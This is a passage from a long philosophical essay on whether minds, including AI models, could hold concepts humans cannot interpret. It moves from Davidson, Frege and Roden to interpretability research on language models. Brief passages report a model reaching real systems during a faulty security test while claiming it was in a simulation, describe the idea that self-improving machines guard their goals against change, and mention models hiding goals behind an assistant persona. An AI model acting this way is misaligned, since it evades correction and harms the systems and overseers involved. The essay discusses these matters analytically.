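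1. Beings with concepts express them in a language, so two sets of concepts differ completely only if nobody can translate one language into the other.
2. We can tell that some noises or marks are a language only by interpreting them.
3. To interpret speakers, we have to work out what they believe and what their words mean at the same time, from the same evidence.
4. We can do this only if we assume that they are right, by our standards, about most ordinary things.
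5. So any speakers we can recognise share most of their beliefs with us, and we can translate much of what they say.
6. So we can give no content to the idea of a language that is wholly untranslatable.

Davidson illustrates the third and fourth steps with two kinds of sailing boat, the ketch and the yawl, which differ in where the smaller mast stands. A ketch sails by, and a friend with good eyesight says, "Look at that handsome yawl." He may have misjudged the mast's position, or he may use "yawl" for what you call a ketch. You can weigh these explanations because you take it for granted that he sees a boat, that it is on the water and that he likes it. If you doubted all of that too, his words could mean anything. Philosophers call this assumption of broad agreement the principle of charity, and Davidson holds that no interpretation can start without it.

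Davidson argues that we can't make sense of alien concepts as ones that produce mostly true sentences we can't translate, because we don't understand what "true" means for a language apart from translation. When we say that the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" is true if snow is white, we are translating it. We couldn't explain in this way what makes an untranslatable sentence true.

Davidson also considers reaching an alien language by small steps. Perhaps we can translate Saturnian, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but Plutonian is too different from English for us to translate. He asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating Plutonian. They might tell us so, but then we would have to wonder whether we had understood them correctly.

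This reply is weak. If we had traded and shared our science with the Saturnians for a century, one surprising claim from them would not make us doubt our whole dictionary. We already believe mathematicians who say they understand a proof we can't follow. So we could have good evidence that something is a language even if we couldn't translate it. But the Saturnians can interpret the Plutonians, so the Plutonians are not an example of minds that nobody can interpret.

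Another objection is that Davidson infers what could exist from what we could recognise. Egyptian hieroglyphs, for example, had meanings throughout the fourteen centuries when nobody could read them. Davidson can accept this, because Jean-François Champollion eventually read them. Davidson's argument concerns a language that no interpreter could ever make sense of, and he doubts that we understand what it would mean for such a language to exist.

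### Frege's logical aliens

Interpretation seems to require some shared logic as well as shared beliefs. In the foreword to his *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893), Gottlob Frege imagined beings whose laws of thought contradict ours, to argue against logicians who thought that the laws of logic describe how human minds work. Those logicians would have to accept that the beings' logic was as good for them as ours is for us. Frege called it "a hitherto unknown type of madness", because he thought the laws of logic determine what follows from what, whoever is thinking. In his view, even if some beings denied that everything is identical with itself, we couldn't suppose that they were right.

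Frege allowed that such beings might exist. If Davidson is right, it would be hard to tell that we had met them. Suppose an alien agrees to what we translate as "it is raining" and also to "it is not raining". If this happens once, the alien may be confused or there may be a light drizzle, but if it happens with every sentence, the best explanation is that we have mistranslated "not". The philosopher W. V. Quine made a similar point in 1960 about travellers' reports of peoples who accept contradictions.

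This applies only to beings who reject our logic everywhere. A being that used quantum logic for electron spins would still agree with us about the weather, so we could start interpreting it from those shared beliefs.

### What Nagel's nine-year-olds show

Nagel replied to Davidson with his story about people with a permanent mental age of nine, who can't understand Maxwell's equations. If these people reasoned as Davidson does, they could wrongly conclude that the idea of concepts beyond their own has no content. Nagel infers that we can't trust this reasoning in our own case either.

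The reply gives us good reason to think that some concepts may be beyond us, but much weaker reason to think that there could be a mind nobody could interpret. Suppose a physicist lives among the nine-year-olds. They can't follow her equations, but they know when she is hungry or wants quiet, and they can see that the bridges she designs stay up. They have excellent reasons to believe that she has thoughts they can't follow, because they can follow so many of her other thoughts. If they couldn't make sense of anything she did, they would lose those reasons.

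Nagel has therefore shown that interpretation can fail in part, even permanently. Davidson's doubts about total failure survive.

### Roden's posthumans

The philosopher David Roden thinks we should take the possibility of uninterpretable agents seriously. He begins with a definition of posthumans that leaves open how they would think. His term "Wide Human" covers people and the things that both depend on them and help keep the whole system going, such as languages, cities, farm animals and toothbrushes. A "wide descendant" is anything that results from a technical process started by part of this system or by an earlier wide descendant. A child from an edited embryo would count. So would a robot designed by another robot, because the definition doesn't require biological ancestry.

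According to Roden's disconnection thesis, a wide descendant is posthuman if technical changes have made it independent of the Wide Human, or if it descends from something that became independent in this way. *Disconnection at the Limit* (Roden 2018) restricts this to agents, since otherwise a phone would become posthuman when its owner threw it away. A community of machines would qualify if it mined its own metal, built its own successors and pursued purposes that no human had set.

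Roden compares disconnection to a new species splitting off from an older one. The new species doesn't have to lose an essence that all members of the older one share. In the same way, posthumans needn't lack any particular human quality, such as rationality or a moral sense.

Independence doesn't make a being hard to understand either. Roden says in his 2013 paper that the disconnection thesis implies nothing about how alien posthumans would be. He imagines some who think together in a rich medium without sentences, and suggests that a few of them might keep enough language to act as go-betweens. He also argues that no posthuman would be uninterpretable in principle, because humans have no fixed essence and so there is no fixed set of things they can't interpret. That conclusion doesn't follow. Chimpanzees presumably have no fixed essence either, but that gives us no reason to think one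 could learn to interpret a physics lecture.

### Bounded and unbounded posthumanism

Roden, in *On Reason and Spectral Machines*, examines the view that we can know in advance what any posthuman agent would have to be like. He calls it anthropologically bounded posthumanism and sets it out in five premises:

1. All agents satisfy certain conditions on thought and action.
2. Any agent that knows it is an agent can correctly infer that these conditions apply to all agents.
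3. Humans know that they are agents.
4. So humans can correctly infer that all agents satisfy the conditions.
5. Posthumans would be agents.

Humans can therefore correctly infer that posthumans would satisfy the conditions. For example, the philosopher Daryl Wennemann holds that agents must be able to justify their actions by reasons and norms they share with a community. If he is right, every posthuman will be a social being, probably with a language, however strange its body.

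On the unbounded view, which Roden prefers, we can't settle this by reflecting on ourselves. Posthumans might be social and talkative or differ from us in ways we can't imagine, and we could find out only by making some or becoming posthuman ourselves.

The second premise of the bounded view is the most doubtful. A fish that knew it was an animal might conclude that all animals have gills, and we could make the same mistake by generalizing from our own kind of agent. To avoid it, we need an argument that some condition belongs to agency itself.

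In *Thought and Talk* (1975), Davidson argues that only creatures with a language have beliefs. To believe something is to hold it true, and he thinks this requires understanding that one might be mistaken. That takes the concept of a belief, which we can have only if we attribute true and false beliefs to others, and he argues that we need a shared language to do that. We say that a dog knows its master is home. But if the master is Mr Smith, the president of the bank, Davidson says we have no real idea how to settle whether the dog knows that Mr Smith is home or that the president of the bank is.

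This doesn't show that dogs have no beliefs. A dog that runs after a ball its owner only pretended to throw can stop, look around and come back. It has corrected a mistake, apparently without any concept of a mistake. We may find it hard to state exactly what the dog believes only because its beliefs are less precise than English sentences.

### Brandom and the rules of reasoning

The philosopher Robert Brandom gives a more elaborate argument for the bounded view in *Making It Explicit* (1994). He starts from Dennett's idea that something has beliefs and desires if we can predict its behaviour well by attributing them to it. By this test, a frog catching flies has beliefs. Brandom objects that the frog's beliefs get their content from the people who interpret it. Those people must have thoughts with content of their own, or they couldn't interpret anything.

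Brandom thinks that our thoughts get their content from the social practice of giving and asking for reasons. When people assert something, they commit themselves to its consequences, and listeners keep track of those commitments. Suppose you see a masked figure in red on a skyscraper and say that Spiderman is climbing the building. You are then committed to the claim that somebody is climbing it. A listener who knows that Spiderman is Peter Parker can conclude that Parker is climbing it, but you aren't entitled to that conclusion until you learn who Spiderman is. If all original thought depends on such a practice, posthuman thinkers would have to hold each other to rules of reasoning too.

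Roden asks what makes a group follow one rule and not another. Brandom agrees that it can't just be a regularity in what people do, and relies on an example from Saul Kripke. Suppose you have only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Your answers fit the rule for addition, but also a rule called "quus", which gives the usual sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. For 68 and 57, addition gives 125 and quus gives 5. Nothing in your past answers shows which rule you were following. It doesn't help much to say that you are disposed to answer 125, because people are also disposed to make mistakes, and someone who often forgets to carry a digit is adding badly rather than following some other rule correctly.

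Brandom himself holds that rules exist because creatures treat each other's actions as correct or incorrect. Creatures without language could have started doing this by rewarding or punishing one another. In his simplest case, a ticket-taker treats a person with a ticket as entitled to enter by letting them in.

Roden draws on the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi to argue that the same problem comes back. When a ticket-taker opens the door for someone with a ticket, the action fits the rule that ticket holders may enter. But it also fits a rule that anyone may enter, or that only ticket holders born within five miles may. It even fits a rule that nobody may enter, if the ticket-taker has made a mistake. If we say that the ticket-taker judges the person to be entitled, we have already assumed a thought with content, and content is what Brandom set out to explain. We could say instead that the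 correct rule is the one a competent interpreter would identify, but then we need to know what counts as a competent interpreter and what one could interpret. Roden concludes that we have our own local ways of interpreting minds and don't know what all possible ways have in common.

This is a serious problem for a theory meant to explain thought through social practice. But Brandom could be right that all thinkers follow rules even if he can't explain how rule-following began. Similarly, people knew that children inherit features from their parents long before anyone knew about genes. The puzzle about quus arises for every theory of meaning, so it would also be a problem for an unbounded theory of posthuman thought. Roden mentions a possible solution from C. B. Martin and John Heil, who treat dispositions as real properties whose effects something else can block. On their view, a tired person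 could still have the disposition to add while giving wrong answers.

Roden calls accounts based on interpretation "unilluminating", but he doesn't claim they are false. His criticism leaves the bounded view without a proof, but it gives no positive reason to expect agents we couldn't interpret.

### An agent that can change any part of itself

In *Reduction, Elimination and Radical Uninterpretability*, Roden gets closer to a positive case by imagining a "hyperplastic" agent, which can make arbitrarily fine changes to any part of its structure while remaining an agent and keeping this ability. If the taste of milk brought back unpleasant memories, a person might need hours of therapy to get rid of the association, but a hyperplastic agent would find the relevant connections in its brain and cut them.

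Roden uses Davidson's theory of anomalous monism to argue that we couldn't interpret such an agent. According to this theory, every mental event is also a physical event, but no strict laws connect descriptions of the mind with descriptions of the brain. When we attribute beliefs to someone, we try to make sense of the person as a whole, and something they do tomorrow may lead us to revise what we said they believed today. Physics has no counterpart to this, so even if we knew exactly how someone's brain was going to change, no law would let us deduce what they would believe afterwards.

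This rarely matters for people, because our brains keep roughly the same design from day to day. If you think the shop closes at six, we can assume you will keep thinking so until you get evidence that it doesn't. A hyperplastic agent couldn't assume this about itself, since its next alteration might delete the belief regardless of the evidence. Its experience of earlier alterations wouldn't be a reliable guide either, because each one might change how the next would work. Roden concludes that it would have no use for talk of beliefs and desires when planning changes to itself or predicting others of its kind. Humans couldn't interpret it either, because the principle of charity requires us to attribute beliefs. In *On Reason and Spectral Machines*, he adds that other kinds of beings might still be able to interpret it.

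Roden's conclusion depends on how often the agent changes itself. Even without strict laws, rough generalisations can be very reliable. An anaesthetist can't deduce from physics that a patient will feel no pain, but is nearly always right about it. If a hyperplastic agent made one small change every morning, we could spend the rest of the day interpreting it. We would fail only if it rewrote itself so quickly and thoroughly that what we learned was out of date before we could use it.

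The agent also needs some stable aims. Roden says it would have an "Agenda", because it would want its changes to achieve certain things without killing it or ending its ability to change. He denies that it could express this agenda in terms of beliefs and desires. But something that makes an agent choose some changes and avoid others functions much like a desire, and Roden's own example begins with an agent that dislikes its memories.

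Roden took the idea of hyperplastic agents from Steve Omohundro's paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Omohundro argued that machines able to improve themselves would usually protect their goals from change, because a machine that acquired new goals would be less likely to achieve its current ones. If so, an agent might keep its goals even if it changed nearly everything else about itself.

Roden could answer that the agenda might specify only a physical pattern. We might see the agent work hard to preserve some arrangement of its circuits but not know why that arrangement mattered. We would understand very little about the agent, but we would know one thing it was trying to do.

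By 2018, Roden described hyperplasticity as an ideal limit that may not be possible in worlds like ours. He uses it to make us less confident that our ideas about agency apply everywhere, but doesn't claim it proves that they fail.

### Replies from Brassier and Negarestani

The philosophers Ray Brassier and Reza Negarestani share Roden's hostility to the idea of a fixed human nature. They also think technology could remake us almost completely, but they expect any serious intelligence to follow norms of reasoning.

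Roden's *Promethean and Posthuman Freedom* describes Brassier's view that free agents act according to rules they can also represent and change, which requires language. Brassier thinks the idea of a rational agent is essential to any conception of knowledge as self-correcting. On this view, an agent that can rewrite itself is free or intelligent only if it can also treat some changes as improvements and others as mistakes.

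Roden replies with an example from jazz. Herbie Hancock once played a note he was certain was wrong, until Miles Davis's response made it sound right. Roden argues that no rule could have permitted the note. If Hancock had already learned such a rule, the note wouldn't have sounded wrong to him, and he couldn't have learned one from a single unexpected response. If this is right, skilled and intelligent action can go beyond any rules the agent accepts. But Hancock and Davis could tell what worked from what didn't, and Hancock could later tell the story to people who understood it. So the example counts against Brassier's emphasis on explicit rules, but it doesn't suggest that an agent could be impossible to interpret.

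Negarestani criticises Roden more directly. Le's *Spirit in the Crypt* (2019) reports that Negarestani's book *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018) rejects the disconnection thesis, along with other accounts of superintelligence as radically different from us. Negarestani objects that these accounts take for granted that a machine could have goals, judge its own values and improve itself. He thinks all of this requires self-knowledge, which only members of a community with a public language can have. His e-flux essay *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part I* makes a related distinction between merely sentient intelligence and minds whose behaviour depends on thought expressed in language. He expects artificial minds to share these basic conditions with us, however much they otherwise differ.

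Independence from humans doesn't make a being unintelligible. A community of machines that mined its own metal, for example, might be easier to understand than a cat. Roden agrees, so this is an objection only to people who think independence alone would make posthumans incomprehensible.

The other objection is that "intelligence" means nothing if we take away all norms of reasoning. In Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), Negarestani writes that "Intelligence that cannot be rendered intelligible is not intelligence." He is arguing against Nick Land, a philosopher who treats success in competition as the final test of intelligence. Negarestani objects that winning doesn't justify the winner or show which of its features made it win. He requires that people be able to reconstruct, challenge and correct anything that claims authority over them, but not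 that everything about a mind be clear from the start.

Le thinks Land can answer Negarestani's earlier objections, and *The philosophical disability of reason* criticises Negarestani for treating whatever thought can't express as simply a failure of the mind. A more basic difficulty is that Legg and Hutter's measure defines "intelligence" without mentioning language or shared reasons, so a solitary machine that never explained itself could score highly.

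But if we found such an agent instead of building it, we would have to work out what counted as an action and a reward for it, which already takes a little interpretation. If we could make no progress even with this, we couldn't apply the measure. Negarestani therefore has good reason to reject intelligence that nobody could make any sense of, but he hasn't shown that making sense of it requires conversation. His requirement also doesn't specify who must be able to understand the mind. Hyperplastic agents might understand one another perfectly in terms that no human could learn.

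### Why call it an agent?

If we can't interpret a hyperplastic being at all, it is unclear why we should call it an agent. Roden raises this problem himself in *Disconnection at the Limit*, as an argument between the sea monsters Scylla and Charybdis. Scylla says there could be agents we can't recognise as agents. Charybdis says this is absurd because anything that is an agent must be recognisable as one, so hyperplastic beings wouldn't be agents.

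Roden's earlier answer didn't mention beliefs. It required only some "functional autonomy", which is an agent's ability to maintain itself by making use of the world. This definition is so broad that bacteria seem to satisfy it. But a hyperplastic being might have no fixed boundary, structure or internal conditions to maintain, and Roden accepts that even his definition may not apply in this extreme case. If it doesn't, he has no criterion for telling when a disconnection has happened. In a post on the blog Synthetic Zero, Roden goes further and says that no model of thought, meaning or subjectivity remains to limit what a posthuman could be.

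Scylla's position isn't absurd in itself. There are prime numbers so large that nobody will ever identify them, but the definition of a prime number still determines which they are. Roden's difficulty is that he has also given up the definition of an agent. If nothing determines what makes something an agent, the word loses the idea of a mind that gave it a use, and we can't distinguish an unrecognisable agent from a thunderstorm.

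He could avoid this by keeping a modest definition. Suppose something reliably brings about certain results in different ways, and finds a new way when we block the old one. We would have good reason to call it an agent even if we couldn't identify any of its beliefs. But we would also know something about what it was trying to achieve, so we would have partly interpreted it.

### Partial and total failure

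We already have texts that we can only partly interpret. Scholars have tried for more than a century to read Linear A, a script used in ancient Crete. They still can't translate most of the words, but nobody doubts that it is writing. Many tablets list goods with numbers beside them, and one group of signs often comes before a number that is the sum of the others, so it evidently means "total". We can follow this much because the Cretans counted in tens and kept accounts, as we do. We might likewise understand a few parts of a posthuman archive but never understand the vast majority of it.

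A total failure of interpretation is much harder to describe. Suppose two people share a secret list of random numbers and use each number once to disguise one letter of a message. An outsider who intercepts the message can't decipher it even with unlimited computing power, because every possible message of that length fits the evidence equally well. Yet the two people are obviously thinking, and the outsider could still learn something by watching them. If they always meet at a station after exchanging messages, some of the messages are probably about meeting there. Interpretation would fail completely only if nothing they ever did was evidence of anything they thought. It would then be hard to say in what sense their thoughts guided their actions.

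A mind might also be unable to act. In 2006, the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and his colleagues scanned the brain of a woman diagnosed as being in a vegetative state. When they asked her to imagine playing tennis, her brain activity resembled that of healthy volunteers imagining the same thing. Her behaviour had given no sign that she understood anything, but she apparently did. So it can be impossible to interpret a real mind from behaviour alone.

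However, Owen's team could interpret the scan only because her brain resembled the volunteers'. We would have no such comparison for a hyperplastic being unlike anything else. We might know its whole structure and predict everything it did, as we might with a complicated machine, without finding it useful to say that it had beliefs. Someone who claimed that it had beliefs would need a reason that didn't apply equally to things without beliefs, such as the weather.

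## Whether AI models already use concepts humans lack

Engineers can read every number inside a language model and repeat any step of its computation exactly, yet they often can't say what the numbers mean. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare these engineers to a physicist who could measure and move every atom at will but still had to work out what the atoms were doing together. If some of these numbers stood for distinctions that no person could grasp, a mind with concepts unavailable to humans would already exist. Pierucci and colleagues call distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept "xeno-representations" and propose a way to look for them.

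### Finding concepts in a model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of thousands of numbers. Many layers then adjust each list in turn, partly by drawing on the lists for earlier tokens. The model uses the final list to calculate how likely each token is to come next. The numbers along the way are called activations. A list of 5,000 numbers fixes a point in a space of 5,000 dimensions, just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper.

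Researchers often look for directions in this space that correspond to concepts. To find a direction for refusal, they can average the activations for requests that the model refuses, do the same for requests that it answers, and subtract the second average from the first. If the averages were (5, 1) and (2, 1), the difference would be (3, 0), an arrow along the first axis. Arditi and colleagues, cited by Pierucci and colleagues, found a direction for refusal in real models. Removing it from the activations made the models refuse much less, and adding it made them refuse more. These changes are evidence that the direction helps cause refusal, since a pattern can accompany refusal without causing it.

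A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labelled examples, to rebuild each list of activations by adding together a few features from a large stock. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and try to name it.

### Four senses of "alien"

People call AI alien for different reasons. Pierucci and colleagues report that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI calls advanced AI an "alien mind" because it comes from a process very unlike biological cognition and because its abilities can't be compared with ours on a single scale. This sense of "alien" concerns capability and is close to what Chilson and Schwitzgebel call strange intelligence.

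A model could also have alien goals, but an alien goal may be easy to state. A machine that wanted to turn the solar system into paperclips would be very unlike us, yet a child could understand its goal. Marks, Lindsey and Olah describe a "Shoggoth" view of language models, named after a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories, in which the underlying model is an agent that merely acts the part of the helpful Assistant and could have "alien or inscrutable" goals of its own. They contrast this with their own suggestion that a model first learns to imitate many characters, and that later training selects one of them, the Assistant.

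The word can also describe ideas that people were unlikely to have. Artiles and colleagues use it for research proposals that make sense but would probably never come from existing groups of scientists. Once a machine has produced such a proposal, scientists can understand and test it.

None of this requires a concept that humans lack. Pierucci and colleagues are interested in a stronger sense, in which a model represents and uses a distinction that humans can't adequately express. They write M for all the distinctions that a model represents and uses, H for the ones in M that people can match with adequate concepts, and X for the remainder:

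X = M \ H

Refusal belongs to H, and xeno-representations are the members of X. Defining X doesn't imply that it has any members, just as defining "even prime numbers greater than 2" doesn't imply that any exist.

Pierucci and colleagues also distinguish finding a representation from knowing what it means. Astronomers can map dark matter by its gravity without knowing what it is made of. Similarly, researchers might know where a feature is, when it is active and what happens when they change it, but not what it represents.

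### More distinctions than descriptions

They argue formally that a model has more possible properties than we have descriptions, where a property is any division of the model's possible states into those that have it and those that don't.

Suppose first that activations can take any value on a continuous scale, so there are infinitely many states. A description is a finite string of symbols, in English, mathematics or code. We can put all such strings in one endless list, shortest first and alphabetically within each length. Each string then has a numbered place, so the strings are countable.

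The properties are not countable. Suppose we number an endless series of states 1, 2, 3 and so on. P1 is the property that the first meaningful description names, P2 is the property that the second names, and so on. We can then define a property Q that state 1 has exactly when it lacks P1, state 2 has exactly when it lacks P2, and so on through the series. Q differs from every property on the list for at least one state, so no description on the list names it. Georg Cantor invented this kind of argument in the nineteenth century.

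We can describe Q here without contradiction because our description refers to what every description in the language names, and no language can consistently do that for itself. A richer language could name Q, but its own list would also miss some properties.

Real computers store numbers with limited precision, so a model running on one has finitely many states. Every property of those states therefore has a finite description, if only a list of the states that have it, but the description may be very long. Twenty units that are each on or off have 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible states. A property can include or exclude each state, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible properties, a number with 315,653 digits. An alphabet of 100 symbols allows only about 10^2000 texts of up to 1,000 characters. Fewer than one property in 10^313,000 can therefore be described in a text that short, and nearly all need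 more than 150,000 characters, about the length of a short book.

The arithmetic is correct, but it applies equally to a row of twenty light switches, a human brain, or any other system with many states. It shows that nameless distinctions are possible almost everywhere, but it isn't evidence about whether a language model uses any. Pierucci and colleagues accept this, and say that most of these properties are arbitrary divisions the model doesn't track. Which ones it does use, they say, is an empirical question.

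Another weakness of the infinite version is that no actual model could use a property that no finite description can name. Everything a model learned in training is in its weights, which fit in a computer file. A program that runs the file can compute every distinction the model makes, so the file is an extremely long but finite description of all of them.

Being able to describe a property is also different from having a concept of it. "States in which feature 4,017 exceeds 3" is a short, exact description of a property, but the feature could still be a xeno-representation if no human concept matched it. Counting descriptions therefore doesn't measure the gap between M and H.

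Pierucci and colleagues also appeal to theorems showing that a large enough network can approximate almost any continuous function. The theorems don't require the network's intermediate steps to make sense to people. This removes one reason for thinking that X must be empty, but it doesn't show that X has members. They acknowledge that training favors human concepts, because language models learn mostly from text that people wrote using human categories.

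### What would count as a candidate

If the question is empirical, we need to know what to look for. Pierucci and colleagues give three criteria for a candidate:

1. Researchers can reliably find the same internal structure across a defined range of contexts.
2. Changing the structure changes what the model computes or does.
3. The available methods give only a weak or unstable account of what it means, although the structure itself is stable.

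For the second criterion, they sensibly recommend comparing each change with random changes of the same size, and testing the effect on new data after the search. They cite Menon and colleagues, who found that features from sparse autoencoders can match something readable in the input but have little influence on what the model does.

The third criterion is much harder to apply. A method might pick out a direction halfway between "French" and "chess". The direction would turn up reliably, and pushing the model along it would have repeatable effects. Some people would label it "French" and others "chess", so the labels would be unstable. It would then meet all three criteria but contain only two ordinary concepts. This could easily happen, because networks pack many features into overlapping directions. Pierucci and colleagues would also like independent methods to recover related structure,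 which would help to catch such mistakes.

A feature may also look meaningless only because nobody has spotted the pattern. One hypothetical feature makes it more likely that the first and fifteenth words of a text both contain the letter "a". Researchers might study examples for weeks without noticing this, but anyone can understand it once told.

Another hypothetical feature, the "syntactic braid", tracks a joint relation between clause depth, word position, punctuation and text length. No ordinary grammatical category corresponds to it, but people often invent such concepts when they need them. For example, engineers calculate the Reynolds number by multiplying a fluid's density by its speed and the width of a pipe, then dividing by the fluid's viscosity. The number corresponds to nothing in everyday experience, yet students learn to use it to predict when a smooth flow will become turbulent.

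The boldest examples from Pierucci and colleagues combine subjects that people keep apart. A model's activations for love and for Gödel's second incompleteness theorem have a midpoint, as any two points do. Pierucci and colleagues agree that this midpoint matters only if the model uses it. They imagine that steering a model towards Gödel could make it describe relationships in terms of consistency, limitation and self-reference. But a poet could deliberately describe relationships this way, and readers would take it as a metaphor.

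### Where researchers have looked

These examples are all invented, and Pierucci and colleagues don't report an actual xeno-representation. They compare the situation to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of extraterrestrials in such a large universe. Networks could organise information in a vast number of ways, yet researchers keep finding refusal, sentiment, truth and other concepts they already had words for.

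Some researchers argue that methods for interpreting AI models favour familiar concepts. To train a classifier that detects sentiment in a model's activations, someone must first label examples by sentiment. Network Dissection compares units in an image model with a fixed vocabulary of objects, materials and colours. Even with sparse autoencoders, researchers usually judge success by whether they can name the features. In an essay published by Oxford's Department of Computer Science, a doctoral student argues that human-centred assumptions may cause searches for alien signals to exclude genuine ones, and says that AI interpretability has a closely related problem.

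The bias is real, so we can't infer from the list of known features that a model contains nothing else. But we also can't use the bias to estimate how much else there is.

The best existing evidence that AI models draw distinctions humans miss comes from the image classifiers Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss, which rely on features of pictures that people can't see. On a generous reading, these features come close to meeting the three criteria. However, the limit may be only in our eyesight. A computer can measure and magnify the patterns the classifiers use, so our failure to see them doesn't show that we couldn't have a concept of them.

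Models that handle smells raise a similar issue. Pierucci and colleagues describe a network that arranged chemicals in a "map" of odours, which predicted responses in the receptors, nerves and behaviour of distantly related animals. Some positions on the map may have no name in any language, but that doesn't mean people can't distinguish them, since people can often tell two smells apart without having a word for either.

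Recent incidents involving AI agents show how easily we could mistake other kinds of obscurity for alien concepts. When Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 reached real computer systems during a faulty security test, it repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Making the truth clearer to it didn't reliably stop the attacks. Anthropic warned against inferring what the model believed from what it had written, and Pierucci and colleagues say the case isn't evidence of a xeno-representation. In another incident, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and investigators struggled to reconstruct events because there was so much material.

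### Representations that a model can put into words

A different approach is to ask which representations a model can talk about, as Gurnee and colleagues (2026) did for several of Anthropic's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations would affect the model's tendency to produce each token, immediately or later. They averaged the results over a thousand texts, because a pattern might lead to a word in one context by accident. This gave them one direction for each token. They called the method the Jacobian lens, after the table of rates of change it uses. The "J-space" consists of the activations that can be built by adding a small number of these directions.

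The lens can reveal steps that never appear in the output. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a model completing the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens shows "spider" partway through, although the word isn't in the prompt or the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. Replacing the "France" pattern with the one for "China" changed its answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. *J-Space*, an explanation of the method on the website Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on a model anyone can download.

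Gurnee and colleagues then split the model's representation of each concept into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part typically accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation. Yet when the researchers used it to replace one concept with another, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. When they used the much larger outside part, this happened in only 5 per cent of trials, even after they scaled the two changes to the same size.

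The J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variation across all activations. Gurnee and colleagues found that the features outside it mostly concern low-level grammar and bookkeeping, so the other nine-tenths is not evidence of thoughts that no one can express. In one of Anthropic's experiments, a model read a passage in Spanish and the researchers changed "Spanish" to "French" in its J-space. The model then said that the language was French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Something outside the J-space still represented the language as Spanish, which is an ordinary human concept. Humans may be able to describe a process that a model can't report, just as a physiologist can explain how people keep their balance even though most people can't.

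Other results suggest that present models do much of their flexible thinking with concepts close to ours. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the strongest J-space directions from a model, it still wrote fluently and classified text well, but its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. If the model had been reasoning with a rich system of wordless concepts, we would expect more of its reasoning to survive.

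The tests used human problems, though, such as finding the number of legs on a spider. A problem whose intermediate steps have no names might take another route through the network. The lens also shows only tokens from the model's vocabulary, so an alien concept would appear as an odd assortment of words, if it appeared at all. Even "prompt injection", the trick of hiding instructions in material that a model reads, appears as two separate words. Gurnee and colleagues report that some readouts are "ones we cannot make sense of". They don't know whether these are noise, concepts without a one-word name, or content they are failing to recognise. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, discuss what the findings mean for consciousness, but whether a workspace is conscious is a separate question from whether its concepts are human.

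Gurnee and colleagues suggest that verbal concepts may be so important in these models because the models can only produce tokens. If so, a model that also generates images might develop a visual part of its workspace. Pierucci and colleagues expect further drift when AI systems train together, because their success then depends on understanding one another. They cite work by Kottur and colleagues, in which agents invented a code that worked almost perfectly but was hard for people to read. However, the agents used the code to describe the colours, shapes and styles of simple objects, which are concepts people already have.

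### None yet or none possible

The phrase "no adequate human concept" can mean that people don't have the concept yet or that they could never acquire it. Pierucci and colleagues don't consistently distinguish the two. They contrast their proposal with cases that don't require a concept humans are "incapable of representing", which suggests the second meaning. But they define H by the concepts available to human interpreters and hope that study will lead to partial translation and sometimes to full understanding, which fits the first.

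On the weaker meaning, xeno-representations would be interesting but not transcendent. If a machine in 1700 had used the concept of entropy, that concept would have been a xeno-representation until physicists worked it out in the nineteenth century. Whether a feature counts would also depend on which people we ask, since it might baffle a linguist and be obvious to a musician. English speakers use "blue" for two colours that Russian names separately, *goluboy* (lighter) and *siniy* (darker), but they can learn the difference in a minute.

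Small networks have already provided examples of unfamiliar methods that people came to understand. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a network had learned to add numbers on a "clock" with 113 hours. It represented the numbers as angles and combined them with rules from trigonometry, such as

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

Few people would think of adding whole numbers this way, but a school pupil who knows the formula can follow it. *We have in fact reverse engineered alien datastructures*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses past successes in interpretability to answer the argument that we couldn't decode a truly alien system. The successes so far involve systems much simpler than a modern language model, so they weaken that argument but don't refute it.

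Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further with the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, their conjecture that people can understand how networks generalise to new cases. A network that generalises must have found some regularity in its training data. A regularity allows a shorter description of the data, and good explanations are also short descriptions. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that compressing a file doesn't necessarily make it easier to understand, so the network's regularity might be compact and still baffle us. They also argue that this branch of interpretability can succeed only if the conjecture is true, which gives researchers in the field a reason to hope for it but isn't evidence for it.

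A model may be able to help put its own concepts into English. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* describes teaching a model a new word for a concept present in some data, then asking it to explain the word in English. The researchers test the explanation by substituting it for the word and checking whether the model behaves the same way. Success would show that English can express enough of the concept to guide the model, but not that a person could use the explanation equally well. Chess players have, however, learned some concepts from a machine.

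Pierucci and colleagues doubt that such help would always be enough. They imagine a model that describes one of its features completely, including which inputs activate it, which other features resemble it and what happens when we change it. They think we might still be unable to translate the feature. But researchers use the same sorts of facts to decide that another feature should be called "refusal". If we had all these facts and still lacked a concept, the most likely reason would be that no summary of them was short enough for a person to think with.

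This is the version of the claim about unknowable minds that survived Yampolskiy's argument from counting states, and it could be true of some feature in a current model. Suppose a feature depended on a thousand conditions that couldn't be grouped, so that changing any one could reverse the result. Volunteers trained on sorted examples might learn to recognise the feature by feel, as people recognise faces. If they hadn't learned after a month, we still wouldn't know whether they ever could.

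## Results people could not have found but can check or learn

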